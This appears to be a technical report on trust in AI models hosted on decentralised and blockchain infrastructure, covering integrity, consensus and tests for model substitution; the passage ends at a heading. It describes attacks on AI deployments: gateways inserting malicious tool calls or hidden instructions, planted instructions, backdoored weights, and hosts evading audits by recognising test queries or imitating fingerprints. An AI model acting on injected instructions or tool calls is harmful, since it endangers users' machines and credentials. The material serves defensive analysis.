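# Security and trust of AI models on decentralised and blockchain infrastructure

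## How AI models run on blockchains and decentralised clouds

Most people who use a large language model send their text to one company, which runs the model in its own data centre and returns an answer. With decentralised hosting, the model may instead run on graphics processors (GPUs) rented from strangers, on the computers of a blockchain that all execute the same program, or at a hosting firm whose chips sign a statement of the code they have loaded. Some of these services use a blockchain for the computation itself, others only for payments or records, and a few not at all.

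### Weights, inference and the price of one request

A language model is a long sequence of arithmetic steps whose constants, called weights, are set during training. The model provider is whoever trains or publishes the weights, and an open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Inference means running the trained model on an input. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

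*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving that a model ran correctly. It writes the operation as y = F(W, x, r), where W is the model's weights, x is the prompt, r is the random seed that settles which of several likely tokens comes next, and y is the answer. A dishonest host can replace W with the weights of a smaller model, choose r to suit itself or cut y short. The user receives only y, so they cannot detect any of these changes.

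Inference has two phases, which *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes as limited by different parts of the machine. During prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt in one pass, stores intermediate results and produces the first token. The speed of this phase depends on how fast the GPU does arithmetic. Decoding then produces the remaining tokens one by one. Each step does little arithmetic but reads a lot of stored data, so memory speed matters most.

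Solberg timed a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 32 billion weights in 64 layers. The prompt took up 4,080 of the tokens and the answer 16. On a single NVIDIA GPU that rents for $2.50 an hour, the request took 1.86 seconds in Solberg's own serving program, which uses only whole numbers, and about one second in SGLang, a common open-source server, at 8-bit precision. The GPU rental for the request therefore cost 0.13 cents in Solberg's program and 0.07 cents in SGLang. Any guarantee about the answer costs extra.

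### Hashes, signatures and ledgers

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the data gives a very different hash, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A host that publishes the hash of its weight file therefore commits to that file, because anyone who checks a different file against the published hash will find that it doesn't match.

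A Merkle tree does the same for data split into pieces. The host hashes each piece, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. To show that a piece belongs under the root, the host supplies the piece and one neighbouring hash per level of the tree. For a model with 32 billion weights, each treated as its own piece, this would take 35 neighbouring hashes. Solberg commits to the weights with a Merkle root, which anyone can recompute from the public model files.

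The owner of a private key can use it to digitally sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the key holder approved the message, but not that the message is true. A node operator (whoever owns or runs a machine that serves the model) can therefore sign a receipt for work they never did.

A blockchain is a ledger kept in identical copies on many computers, called nodes. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, models it as a deterministic state machine. The state s holds every balance and every program's memory. A user submits a transaction t, and a fixed rule δ determines the next state, s′ = δ(s, t). Nodes that apply the same transactions in the same order end up with the same state. They agree on the order through a procedure called consensus, and the nodes that take part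 in it are called validators. A smart contract is a program stored in this shared state that the nodes run independently.

Since anyone can start a thousand nodes, a chain needs a way to limit votes. Bitcoin requires a computation that is hard to do but easy to check. Many newer chains weight votes by stake, which is money that a validator deposits and can lose if others establish that it cheated, a penalty called slashing. Under proof of authority, only nodes on an approved list validate transactions. Most chains pay in their own digital currency. The industry also calls units of this currency tokens, but this report calls them coins to avoid confusion with the text tokens of a model.

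### Five arrangements

The most direct way to run a model on a blockchain is to store its weights in a smart contract and have the nodes run the computation. This is possible on Internet Computer, a public blockchain developed by the Swiss foundation DFINITY, where smart contracts are called canisters. Every node in the group that hosts a canister repeats the computation. Aerni, Fluck and Becker, in *On-chain LLM inference under instruction budgets, measured live on ICP mainnet*, ran a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights this way. Each call generated 29 tokens before reaching the network's limit of 40 billion instructions. They also held a ten-turn chat on a group of 13 nodes. Their formula for instruction use implies that a call to Qwen2.5-32B, which is about 65 times larger, would reach the instruction limit before finishing a single token.

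DFINITY moved the computation for larger models off the chain. Its *Introducing the LLM Canister* estimates that, even with the speed-ups then envisaged, contracts could hold models of only about one billion weights, whereas more useful models start at around eight billion. A developer's contract instead sends its prompt to a shared contract, the LLM canister, which queues it. Separate servers, called "AI workers", poll the queue, run the model and return the answer to the LLM canister, which passes it to the original contract. At launch, DFINITY controlled both the canister and the workers, and one of its engineers said in the discussion that the workers were temporarily forwarding prompts to an outside provider. The chain's validators agree on what a worker reported, but the launch design does not have them check how the worker produced it.

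The project's current documentation, Internet Computer's *AI inference*, describes the same service as running "onchain" and as verifiable by the network because a shared random value seeds each answer. This is hard to reconcile with the launch design, since a shared seed fixes r but not the rest of the computation. The DFINITY engineer had reported that the GPU software tried so far gave varying outputs even for a fixed seed. The service offers one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and accepts prompts of up to 10 KiB, which is too small for a 4,080-token prompt (roughly 16 kilobytes of English).

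In Bittensor, the chain mostly handles money and scores, while participants do the computing on their own machines. The network consists of subnets, each with an owner who sets a task, such as serving open-weight models. Miners compete at the task, other participants score their answers, and the protocol mints its coin, TAO, to pay them. TAO holders steer new coins towards a subnet by staking on it. The scorers are called validators, but they are distinct from the nodes that maintain the chain. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, a single organisation, the Rao Foundation, operates those nodes under proof of authority.

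Lin and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* that unpaid volunteers have no motive to cheat, while a paid worker can save money through model substitution, which means passing off a smaller model as the one the customer ordered. Their design for an open market separates five roles: a requester, a gateway that matches requests to machines, a worker, an auditor and a settler who releases the money. One operator may hold several of these roles at the start.

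A home GPU often lacks the memory for a large model, but several machines can split the model between them. Petals pioneered this approach by letting volunteers each host some of a model's layers and pass intermediate results along. Parallax adds a scheduler that first assigns consecutive layers to each GPU. The scheduler favours using few machines per copy of the model and keeps each copy within one region. For every request, it then picks the fastest path from the first layer to the last, using delay measurements that the machines publish every second or two. Tong and colleagues measured Parallax's throughput at 1.58 times that of earlier decentralised systems on average, and 3.6 times at best.

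The preference for few machines makes sense for Qwen2.5-32B, because each layer passes 5,120 numbers per token to the next. At two bytes per number, a 4,096-token request sends about 42 megabytes each time it moves to another machine. Over a link of 100 megabytes a second, that takes 0.4 seconds, almost as long as SGLang needs for the entire prefill on one GPU. Any machine along the path can also corrupt the final answer.

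Phala and NEAR AI are hosting companies that run models inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) traces the path of a request. The user encrypts the prompt, and a gateway such as the reseller Venice may pass it on. Inside the protected machine, a proxy program decrypts the prompt and gives it to the model server on the GPU. The hardware signs an attestation of which code is running, and anyone can compare that with the published fingerprints of the open source code. Public logs keep the record for later auditors. Smart contracts can also hold such records. Xia and colleagues describe ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard with registries for the identity, reputation and validation of AI agents.

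| System | Gateway | Node operator | Keeper of the chain or record | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in an Internet Computer contract | None needed | Every node that hosts the contract | The same nodes | Author of the contract |
| LLM canister | The canister itself | DFINITY, at launch | Internet Computer's nodes | DFINITY |
| Bittensor | Differs by subnet | Miners | Rao Foundation | Subnet owners; Rao Foundation for the chain |
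| Parallax | Its scheduler | Several GPU owners per request | No chain; a shared table of delays | The company Gradient and academic partners |
| Phala, NEAR AI | Optional, e.g. Venice | The hosting company | Public logs or a contract | The hosting company and open-source projects |

All five also depend on a model provider, such as Alibaba for Qwen or Meta for Llama, and on chip makers. With attested servers, the chip maker matters most, because Intel, AMD or NVIDIA hardware produces the evidence of which code is running.

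### Why people want this

The motive projects advertise most is distrust of a single host. Internet Computer argues on its promotional page, *Run AI models as real smart contracts*, that nobody can inspect weights as they would source code, so users need some other assurance that a model hasn't been tampered with. It also wants models that businesses rely on to survive outages and censorship. Bittensor's stated aim is more political. In the Blockworks filing, it describes frontier models as built by a handful of corporations and inheriting those corporations' values.

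Decentralising the hosting solves only part of that. A miner who serves Qwen or Llama still serves weights that a corporation trained. Closed models cannot move to independent machines because their owners do not release the weights. When developers asked DFINITY for Claude and Grok, an engineer replied that reaching them through the workers would add no real trust over calling the companies' own services. One developer in the same discussion had already gone back to Claude because of the quality of Llama's output.

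Another attraction is earning money from idle hardware, though the earnings are small. Lin and Zhang use the published prices of BeeNet, an early version of their market, where a GPU owner earns $0.056 per million tokens. At their assumed electricity price, a card that serves one user at a time uses $0.078 of power to produce those tokens, so the owner loses money. If the card handles enough requests at once to quadruple its output, the power costs $0.019, which is less than the owner earns. Data centres are better placed to keep their machines that busy. Darkbloom, a network that rents out idle Macs, warned its members in autumn 2026 that earnings would fall. Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* (2026) put the median for Darkbloom's 50 top earners at about $160 a month, or $37 if earnings fell by 77%, as the price of Anthropic's tokens recently had.

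Another use is smart contracts that act on a model's output. One developer in the DFINITY discussion wanted several models to vote on proposals in an organisation whose rules are written in a smart contract. If a contract moves money based on a model's answer, someone has a reason to falsify that answer, so this use most needs a check that other people can repeat.

### How large the market is

Seven crypto-native providers processed 226 billion text tokens a day in October 2026, 7.5 times their January volume (EconoTimes, *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October*, 2026). OpenRouter, a gateway to many competing hosts, handled 137 trillion in one week of early September, or nearly 20 trillion a day. The seven providers' daily volume was about 1% of OpenRouter's, though the counts partly overlap. China used 140 trillion tokens a day in March (Global Times,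 *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion*, 2026), about 600 times the seven providers' October volume.

Miller estimates that hosts relying on TEEs handled 0.5% or less of OpenRouter's traffic in November. Their position is also fragile. Phala received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter until 11 November and none afterwards, apparently because OpenRouter disconnected it over a security breach. Coin prices are a poor substitute for traffic counts. FXStreet's *Why crypto AI segment may never catch up to mainstream AI boom?* sets a $22 billion valuation of AI-related coins beside a $376 billion forecast for the AI market, but the coins' market value and the industry's size are different kinds of quantity.

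### Whether any of it needs a blockchain

Samuele Marro, who heads the Institute for Decentralized AI and is a doctoral student at Oxford, thinks much of decentralised AI does not need a blockchain. In the MPost interview *Oxford’s AI Researcher Samuele Marro On Decentralized AI And Blockchain*, he describes teams that issue a coin or even build a new chain because people equate decentralisation with blockchain, when a database or a peer-to-peer network would be enough.

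Marro's technical argument is that large numbers of AI agents dealing with each other in pairs would overwhelm a blockchain, because all interactions pass through one shared channel. Increasing the channel's capacity raises the demands on each node, so fewer people can afford to run one. Private dealings also gain little from a public record. Marro does see a use for blockchains in payments between parties without a legal identity, contracts that execute automatically and public proof that something happened. Coins can also fund expensive training, but the people running a project may then start to prioritise its coin's price.

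The five arrangements support Marro's view to a fair degree. Parallax coordinates its GPUs without a ledger. Lin and Zhang prevent the operator from rewriting records unnoticed by using an append-only public log, like the one that already tracks website security certificates. Attested hosting can use the same kind of log. A model that runs inside a smart contract does need a blockchain, and so does an answer that a contract will act on.

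Open GPU markets are the harder case because someone has to hold the deposits, pay honest workers and confiscate cheats' money, and strangers may not want a company to do it. A smart contract can do it if the chain it runs on is independent of the people running the market. Bittensor's chain is not yet independent. The Rao Foundation controls the nodes, and Blockworks reports that any two of three key holders, all employees of the Opentensor Foundation, can replace the chain's software without a vote of coin holders. In June 2026, co-founder Jacob Steeves published a roadmap for reaching full decentralisation by about December 2027.

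## What integrity, verifiability and tamper resistance each promise

The Internet Computer calls its language-model service verifiable, Bittensor promises independence from a handful of corporations, and Phala and NEAR AI offer privacy. A host can keep any one of these promises and break the others, so each property needs its own definition.

### Five properties

Integrity is a property of a single answer. An answer y has integrity if y = F(W, x, r), where W is the set of weights fixed by a public commitment, x is the prompt exactly as the user sent it, and r is a random seed that the server did not choose. F is the complete procedure for producing the answer, including the number format, the temperature (which controls how randomly each token is picked) and the stopping rule. Solberg computes r by hashing a random number from the client together with the commitment, the prompt and the settings.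 This prevents the server from trying seeds until it likes the answer, unless it refuses requests and waits for the client to send a new number. Clients can guard against that by counting refusals.

Verifiability means that someone other than the host can establish integrity, so an honest host that nobody can check provides integrity without verifiability. A claim of verifiability is incomplete unless it states who can check, when, and with what data. Anyone can check one of Solberg's proofs at any later time without the weights, but they need the full prompt and answer. In the open market that Lin and Zhang propose, an auditor checks the work by repeating the job. The auditor needs the weights, the prompt and suitable hardware, and has to finish before the worker's pay is released.

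Tamper resistance concerns who can alter the code, the weights or the records, and whether others would notice. A commitment, such as a hash on a blockchain, makes a change detectable but doesn't stop an operator from loading a different file. A system whose host can swap the model at any time has little tamper resistance, even if its answers have had integrity because the host has answered every request correctly for a year.

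Confidentiality limits who can read the prompt, the answer and, for closed models, the weights. It often conflicts with verifiability because the checker needs the prompt. Lin and Zhang compromise by publishing only commitments and receipts, restricting access to prompts while an audit is still possible, and then deleting them.

Availability means that the user gets an answer in time. If three home computers are each online 90% of the time and fail independently, at least one is online 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.1³). Lin and Zhang warn that real failures are correlated, for example when machines share a power supply or network. Cryptography doesn't help much with availability, since it can't force a server to respond.

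### Hard cases

Suppose a host stores the answer to a common prompt and sends it to the next person who asks. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so a fresh run would give the same y and nothing fails. At a higher temperature, the new user's random number should have led to a new r, so the stored answer fails integrity even though the right model produced it.

A 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model has different weights, so integrity fails if the host committed to the 16-bit file but serves the 4-bit copy, however similar the answers are. Integrity holds if the host published the hash of the 4-bit file and described it as 4-bit, and users can then decide whether to accept the loss of accuracy. Solberg's own proofs similarly cover an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, whose most likely next token matches the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions in a test text.

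Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, use the term silent truncation for a gateway that drops part of a conversation or a reply without telling the user. Dropping part of the conversation changes x, so integrity fails. A shortened reply fails integrity only if F includes a stopping rule, because the model really produced every token the user receives. Solberg's version of the rule requires the answer to end with a stop token or reach the agreed maximum length, with no earlier stop token. Without this rule, a host could return only 8 of the 16 answer tokens in the Qwen2.5-32B example and still prove them correct.

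Adding a hidden instruction also changes x. The host may have a valid proof for the longer prompt, so the client has to compare the prompt in the proof with its own. If the service discloses the instruction, the user can count it as part of x and integrity holds. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays, which are gateways that resell other companies' models. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. Either a long hidden instruction or false accounting could explain the surplus. Even the smallest surplus would double the reported input for a 4,080-token prompt. One relay, where the researchers could check the account balance, charged for the extra tokens.

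Integrity fails when a host runs the wrong model, even if the answer is correct, so a user can't infer integrity from being satisfied with the answers. If the host faithfully runs a sabotaged model, none of the five properties fails, because the commitment establishes only which weights ran, and the trainer may have put hidden behaviour into them.

### Attackers and their targets

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern models in use, sorts attackers by role: developer, deployer, end user and anyone who retrains a published model. Decentralised hosting splits the deployer's role among several parties, each with different opportunities to attack.

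| Attacker | The answer | The prompt | Code, weights and records | The service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Picks a cheaper model, adds instructions, edits the reply | Reads and stores it, unless the user encrypts it for the node | Misstates usage and charges | Drops or delays requests |
| Node operator | Runs other weights, cuts the reply short, makes it up | Reads it in memory, unless a TEE prevents this | Loads a different weight file | Switches the machine off |
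| Model provider, or anyone who retrains its weights | Trains in a hidden behaviour | No access, unless it also hosts | Publishes altered weights under the old name | Little power once others have copies |
| Chip maker | Signs for code that never ran | Leaves a way into the TEE | Lets altered code pass as the original | Revokes the keys that attestation needs |
| Holders of upgrade keys | Switch the model | Add code that logs prompts | Replace code or configuration | Shut the system down |
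| Chain validators | Agree on a false result | Read whatever is on the chain | Rewrite recent records | Refuse transactions |
| Other users | Plant instructions in text that the model will read | Exploit leaks between users | Exploit bugs | Flood it with requests |

One company may appear in several of these rows, and attackers may work together. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, and judged none adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

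The connection to a gateway is usually encrypted, but a typical gateway decrypts the request before passing it on, so it can read and change everything. This is most dangerous for agents, because they act on tool calls, which are the model's requests to run a command or fetch a file. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a coding agent runs a tampered tool call with the same permissions as the developer whose machine it is on. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement of 428 commodity routers, of which nine inserted malicious tool calls and 18 abused credentials that passed through them. Wu and colleagues confirmed no such insertion in 3,332 replies to coding and set-up tasks, but their requests were standalone and contained no real credentials, so they may not have triggered an attack aimed at working agents. Four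 of the relays they tested did return tool calls that the request had explicitly forbidden.

### Evidence that hosts substitute models

Most of the evidence comes from resellers of closed models rather than decentralised networks. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied shadow APIs, unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 where the official service is expensive or unavailable. Their paper, *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services used in 187 research papers. In late 2025 they tested eight models at each of three popular services, 24 combinations in all. Their main tool was LLMmap, a program that sends fixed questions to a model and compares its answers with a library of known models to find the closest match.

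In 11 of the 24 cases, the replies matched a model other than the advertised one. One service's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On two services, DeepSeek's reasoning model resembled the version that doesn't reason step by step. Zhang and colleagues also ran LLMmap on six services of their own, where they knew which model was answering. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, so most of the 11 mismatches are probably real.

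It is less certain which model answered instead. GPT-5 from two services matched GLM-4-9B, a model with nine billion weights, but its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. A model that small should do far worse than GPT-5, so a stronger model probably answered at least some of the questions.

In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services but scored about 37% on medical exam questions, against 84% through Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off, which would mean that W in the equation was correct but F was not.

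Users would struggle to notice some of these swaps. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% and GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%. The gap was large only on AIME, a mathematics competition, where they scored 3.3% and 14.4% respectively.

Wu and colleagues found similar problems about a year later with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They used knowledge questions that the official model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss. Accuracy differed from the official service at seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price, and at two of the ten that did not. This suggests that a low price is a warning sign, but the sample is small (p = 0.07), and in the shadow API study price did not predict how much accuracy fell. They also retested 35 relay-model pairs 11 to 18 days later, and the result changed for seven of them, so a single test result is weak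 evidence of how a relay will perform a month later.

On 5 May 2026, NEAR AI, an attested host, routed a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 to Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a smaller model, without telling the user. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that retests such hosts every day, reports that a client program discovered the swap by comparing the name of the model served with the name requested. The registry gives no reason for the swap, but a fallback or a configuration error seems more likely than fraud, because a fraudster would be unlikely to report the substitute's real name. An attestation shows which code a machine has loaded, but the client still has to check that this is what it asked for.

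Nobody has run a comparable survey of open GPU markets, but the incentive there is the same. Qwen2.5-7B has about a quarter of the weights of the 32B version, so a node operator who ran it in place of the 32B version could cut the GPU rental for the 4,096-token request from 0.07 cents to very roughly 0.02 cents and keep the difference on every request.

### Tests that need only the text of replies

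A user without special access can only study the service's output. The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that instructing Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models to say they were Llama usually defeated this test. Benchmarks are also poor at detecting compression. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. A host can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

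Comparing replies word for word doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues turned off the randomness and sent the same 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of two open-weight models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because GPUs and serving programs differ in their arithmetic.

Statistical tests avoid this problem by comparing many replies at once. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own favourites. The auditor puts five such questions to the official model 1,000 times each and stores the counts, then puts them to the suspect service 50 times each. For every question, the auditor computes Pearson's chi-squared statistic,

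χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count,

where the expected counts assume that both services have the same preferences. Suppose the official model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies and the suspect service in 20 of 50. The pooled share is 59%, so the suspect should have picked 7 about 29.5 times. The statistic comes to 7.9, and two identical services would differ this much only 0.5% of the time (p = 0.005).

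The auditor then combines the p-values of the five questions:

T = (1/5) Σ tan(π(½ − pⱼ)), and p = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

A very small pⱼ makes its term very large, while a pⱼ of 0.5 adds zero, so one revealing question can decide the result. If the other four values in the example were all 0.5, the combined p would be about 0.025, below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the auditor would flag the service.

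Miao and colleagues tested this on 16 models, substituting each for each of the others. For the four advertised models whose error rates they studied in detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. The 250 requests cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents, plus a one-off 6 to 96 cents for the official model's counts. An audit costs roughly 4 to 70 times as much as the GPU rental for the Qwen2.5-32B request, but it assesses the whole service rather than one answer.

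A dishonest host can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a substitute model. Cai and colleagues found that an earlier statistical test did about as well as chance when 20% of the replies came from an 8-bit copy. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) worked out how many queries an auditor needs in this case. Their test, IRIS, uses requests for random digits or strings. Let ε be the share of requests sent to the substitute, and q the chance that a reply from the substitute looks clearly unlike the real model's. The probability that m queries produce no such reply is (1 − εq)^m. Keeping this below δ takes about ln(1/δ)/(εq) queries, which is about 67 when ε = 5%, q = 0.9 and δ = 5%.

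Measurements on commercial models fit this pattern, with about 64 queries needed when the host swaps 5% of requests and 8 when it swaps 40%. The formula assumes that the real model almost never produces a suspicious reply. When the models resemble each other, the number of queries grows with 1/ε² instead. Of 272 pairs of commercial models, 54 were too hard to tell apart for the main experiment, including some within the Qwen3 family. A node operator who wants to avoid detection would probably substitute a closely related model.

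Greater sensitivity also brings more false alarms. IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same open-weight model, which its developers attribute to differences in compression and GPU software. Undisclosed compression violates integrity but using different, legitimate GPU software doesn't, and an auditor can't tell from the text of the replies which is responsible. Settings can also cause false alarms. When Miao and colleagues added an instruction, such as to answer in lower case, their test flagged an unchanged DeepSeek model in at least 99% of audits. The problem matters a lot for open-weight models because there may be no official service to compare with, so the auditor has to choose a reference set-up, and honest hosts may differ from it.

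A host can also recognise the audit and send its questions to the real model, since five odd questions repeated 50 times each are easy to spot. Wu and colleagues also mention GhostPrint, a method for training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. No such test can verify confidentiality, because a relay that stores every conversation can return exactly the same text as one that deletes them.

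Even a perfect text-only test would evaluate a service over many replies, but a smart contract that is about to pay out money based on one answer needs evidence about that answer. That evidence has to come from the computation, in the form of values from inside the model, a proof, a hardware signature or a repeat of the whole run.

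## Running a model inside a smart contract

The most direct way to check a model's answer is to repeat the whole run. This happens by default when the model is stored in a smart contract, because every node that hosts the contract runs the model. The Internet Computer is the main example here because developers have measured language models running on it.

### From prompt to signed answer

The Internet Computer divides its nodes into groups called subnets, many of which have 13 members. Each contract lives on one subnet, and only that subnet's nodes execute it. A call to a model in a contract goes through five steps:

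1. The user signs a message containing the prompt and sends it to a node, which shares it with the rest of the subnet.
2. The nodes agree on the order of messages. In each round, a shared random value picks a leader, who proposes a block of messages, and the others vote on it. As Decentralized Thoughts' *Consensus by Dfinity* (2022) explains, a node that sees only one approved block in a round then broadcasts a commit vote. With 13 nodes, nine commit votes make the block final.
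3. Every node runs the contract on the same messages in the same order.
4. Each node hashes its new state into a Merkle tree and signs the root with its own share of the subnet's private key. Nine shares combine into one ordinary signature.
5. The user receives the answer, the hashes that connect it to the root, and the signature.

No machine ever holds a subnet's whole private key. According to Internet Computer's *Subnet Keys and Subnet Signatures*, a client needs only the subnet's public key to check a result, so the check can run in an ordinary web page. The client needs neither the model's weights nor a copy of the chain. If it doesn't know the subnet's public key, it can check a second signature, from the network's root subnet, that certifies the key.

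The nodes also use the signature scheme to generate the random seed r. Each message has only one valid signature under a given key, so the nodes can sign an agreed message and hash the signature to get a number that none of them could choose.

These guarantees apply only to update calls. The network also offers query calls, which are faster because a single node answers them. A user who runs a model through a query therefore has to trust that node to return the correct output.

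### Why the limit is one third

Suppose that up to t of a subnet's n nodes are faulty, meaning that they crash, lie or collude. The honest nodes can't wait for all n votes, because the faulty ones may never vote, so they have to go ahead after n − t. Any two groups of n − t nodes have at least 2(n − t) − n = n − 2t members in common. If two conflicting blocks each collected n − t votes, those common members must have voted for both, which an honest node never does. The protocol therefore needs at least one honest node in every overlap, so the overlap has to be larger than t:

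n − 2t > t, which means t < n/3.

*Internet Computer Consensus* (Camenisch, Drijvers and colleagues, 2021) builds the protocol on this assumption. It cites a 1983 result as showing that no protocol can do better if the network may delay messages indefinitely.

For 13 nodes, t is 4 and the quorum is 9. Any two quorums share at least five nodes, so four faulty nodes can't make up the whole overlap.

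Five colluding nodes in a 13-node subnet can halt it by refusing to vote, since the eight honest nodes are one short of a quorum. If the colluding nodes can also delay messages between the honest nodes, they can split the honest nodes into two groups of four and vote for a different block in each. Both blocks then have nine votes, and the subnet has two conflicting histories. This would let someone spend the same money twice, but it wouldn't be enough to forge a model's answer, because the honest nodes in both groups still run the model correctly and sign only what they computed. The attackers would need nine nodes to sign an answer that the model never gave.

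### Drawing 13 nodes from a pool

If a subnet drew its nodes independently from a large pool in which a share p were dishonest, the chance of getting at least k dishonest nodes would be

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(13, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹³⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 13.

| Dishonest share of the pool | 5 or more of 13 (can break agreement) | 9 or more of 13 (can sign anything) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65%, or 1 in 155 | 1 in 2 million |
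| 20% | 9.9%, or 1 in 10 | 1 in 6,000 |

Doubling the dishonest share from 10% to 20% makes a broken subnet about 15 times as likely. The network has many subnets, with a target of 60 for ordinary applications. If all 60 had 13 nodes drawn in this way, a 10% dishonest share would give a 32% chance that at least one subnet had five or more dishonest nodes. With a 20% share, about six subnets would have that many on average.

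### Who owns the nodes

The Internet Computer doesn't choose the nodes in a subnet independently of one another. DFINITY's selection tool favours nodes that raise the subnet's Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of parties that together control more than a third of the subnet. The tool breaks ties with a reproducible random choice. A subnet with 13 separate owners has a coefficient of 5.

Taking each node in a subnet from a different provider helps against an attacker who owns many machines under one name. Internet Computer's *node providers* lists 90 providers and 1,200 machines. If a subnet takes one node from each of 13 providers and nine of the 90 are dishonest, the chance of five or more dishonest nodes falls from 0.65% to 0.27%. With 18 dishonest providers, it falls only from 9.9% to 8.2%. These figures assume that the 90 providers are in fact separate.

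Reviewers have questioned that assumption. In *Adjusting Target Topology for Caffeine Scaling*, Lorimer examined proposals for new 13-node subnets. Lorimer voted against one that had 13 providers, 13 data centres and 13 data-centre owners in ten countries, because Lorimer considered two of the providers, both with nodes in Belgium, to be part of a single cluster. Other reviewers voted in favour, though one of them asked DFINITY to take a position on the suspected cluster. If Lorimer is right, four parties (the cluster and any three other providers) would together control five nodes.

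The same subnet had two nodes each in Belgium, Singapore and the United States, so three governments acting together could seize six. *Subnet Management* records a working subnet whose 13 data centres had only 11 owners, until a proposal replaced two of the nodes. MEXC's *Internet Computer Launches First National Subnet in Switzerland at Davos 2026* (2026) describes the Swiss Subnet, which has all 13 nodes in Switzerland. This suits customers who want their data to stay there, but one government could reach every node. Aerni and colleagues ran their ten-turn chat on the Swiss Subnet.

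Subnets also fail together more often than the formula implies, because they share providers. Two of the proposed subnets that the reviewers examined had seven of their 13 providers in common, and any five of those seven could break agreement on both subnets.

Camenisch and colleagues assume that the adversary chooses which nodes to corrupt before the protocol starts. But the providers' names are public and a subnet runs for years, so instead of relying on luck, an attacker can look up a particular contract's 13 hosts and try to bribe five of them, however honest the rest of the pool is.

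Having different owners run the nodes does not protect against a fault that all the nodes share. The nodes all run the same software, so a bug in it can produce 13 identical wrong answers with a valid signature. Anyone with permission to upgrade the contract can also replace the model on every node at once.

The honest-majority assumption is therefore most convincing for answers that are worth little to an attacker. Forging an answer requires nine of the 13 nodes, which are mostly run by separate companies, and that is a lot of effort to fake a chatbot's output. The assumption is less reassuring for a contract that controls a lot of money, particularly since five nodes are enough to stop the contract or split its history.

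### Limits on size and speed

Replication multiplies the computation by the number of nodes. It also requires determinism, since nodes whose outputs differ even slightly produce different hashes and can't combine their signatures. Contracts on the Internet Computer run as WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, on CPUs, which avoids the variation in GPU output. Aerni and colleagues got identical bytes from a local test machine, the Swiss Subnet and a standard public subnet.

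The network also caps the instructions in each call so that no contract can block the others. Internet Computer's *resource limits* lists caps of 5 billion instructions per query and 40 billion per update call. Running 40 billion instructions takes 20 seconds at the network's target speed, though Demergent Labs' *Limitations TL;DR* gives about 10 seconds. The documentation lists a 6 GiB cap on a contract's working memory. A contract can keep another 500 GiB in slower storage, but one update call can read only 2 GiB of it.

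Aerni and colleagues found a simple rule for how many tokens fit in one call:

tokens per call ≈ B / (2αP),

where B is the instruction limit, P is the number of weights and α is the software's overhead, which averaged about 1.53 across 11 models. The factor of 2 is there because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Almost all the work is matrix multiplication, so faster code for that one operation is the main way to reduce α.

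For Qwen2.5-32B, the rule gives 0.4 tokens per call, or about 98 billion instructions per token. Without the cap, each of the 13 nodes would have to spend about 56 hours on the 4,096-token request at the target speed, compared with one second on a GPU. Processing the prompt in batches might cut this to a third, judging by the results for a small text-search model. Memory is an even tighter limit. At 8 bits per weight, the model needs 32 GB, so a contract would need 15 calls to read all the weights from storage once, which it must do for each token it generates.

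The half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 could handle the request in 24 to 47 minutes, using about 141 calls of 29 tokens each. This assumes that reading a prompt token takes as long as writing one. A contract runs only one update at a time and a subnet runs at most four, so a whole subnet could generate roughly 6 to 12 tokens a second with this model, provided no other contract needed the processors.

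### What has run on-chain

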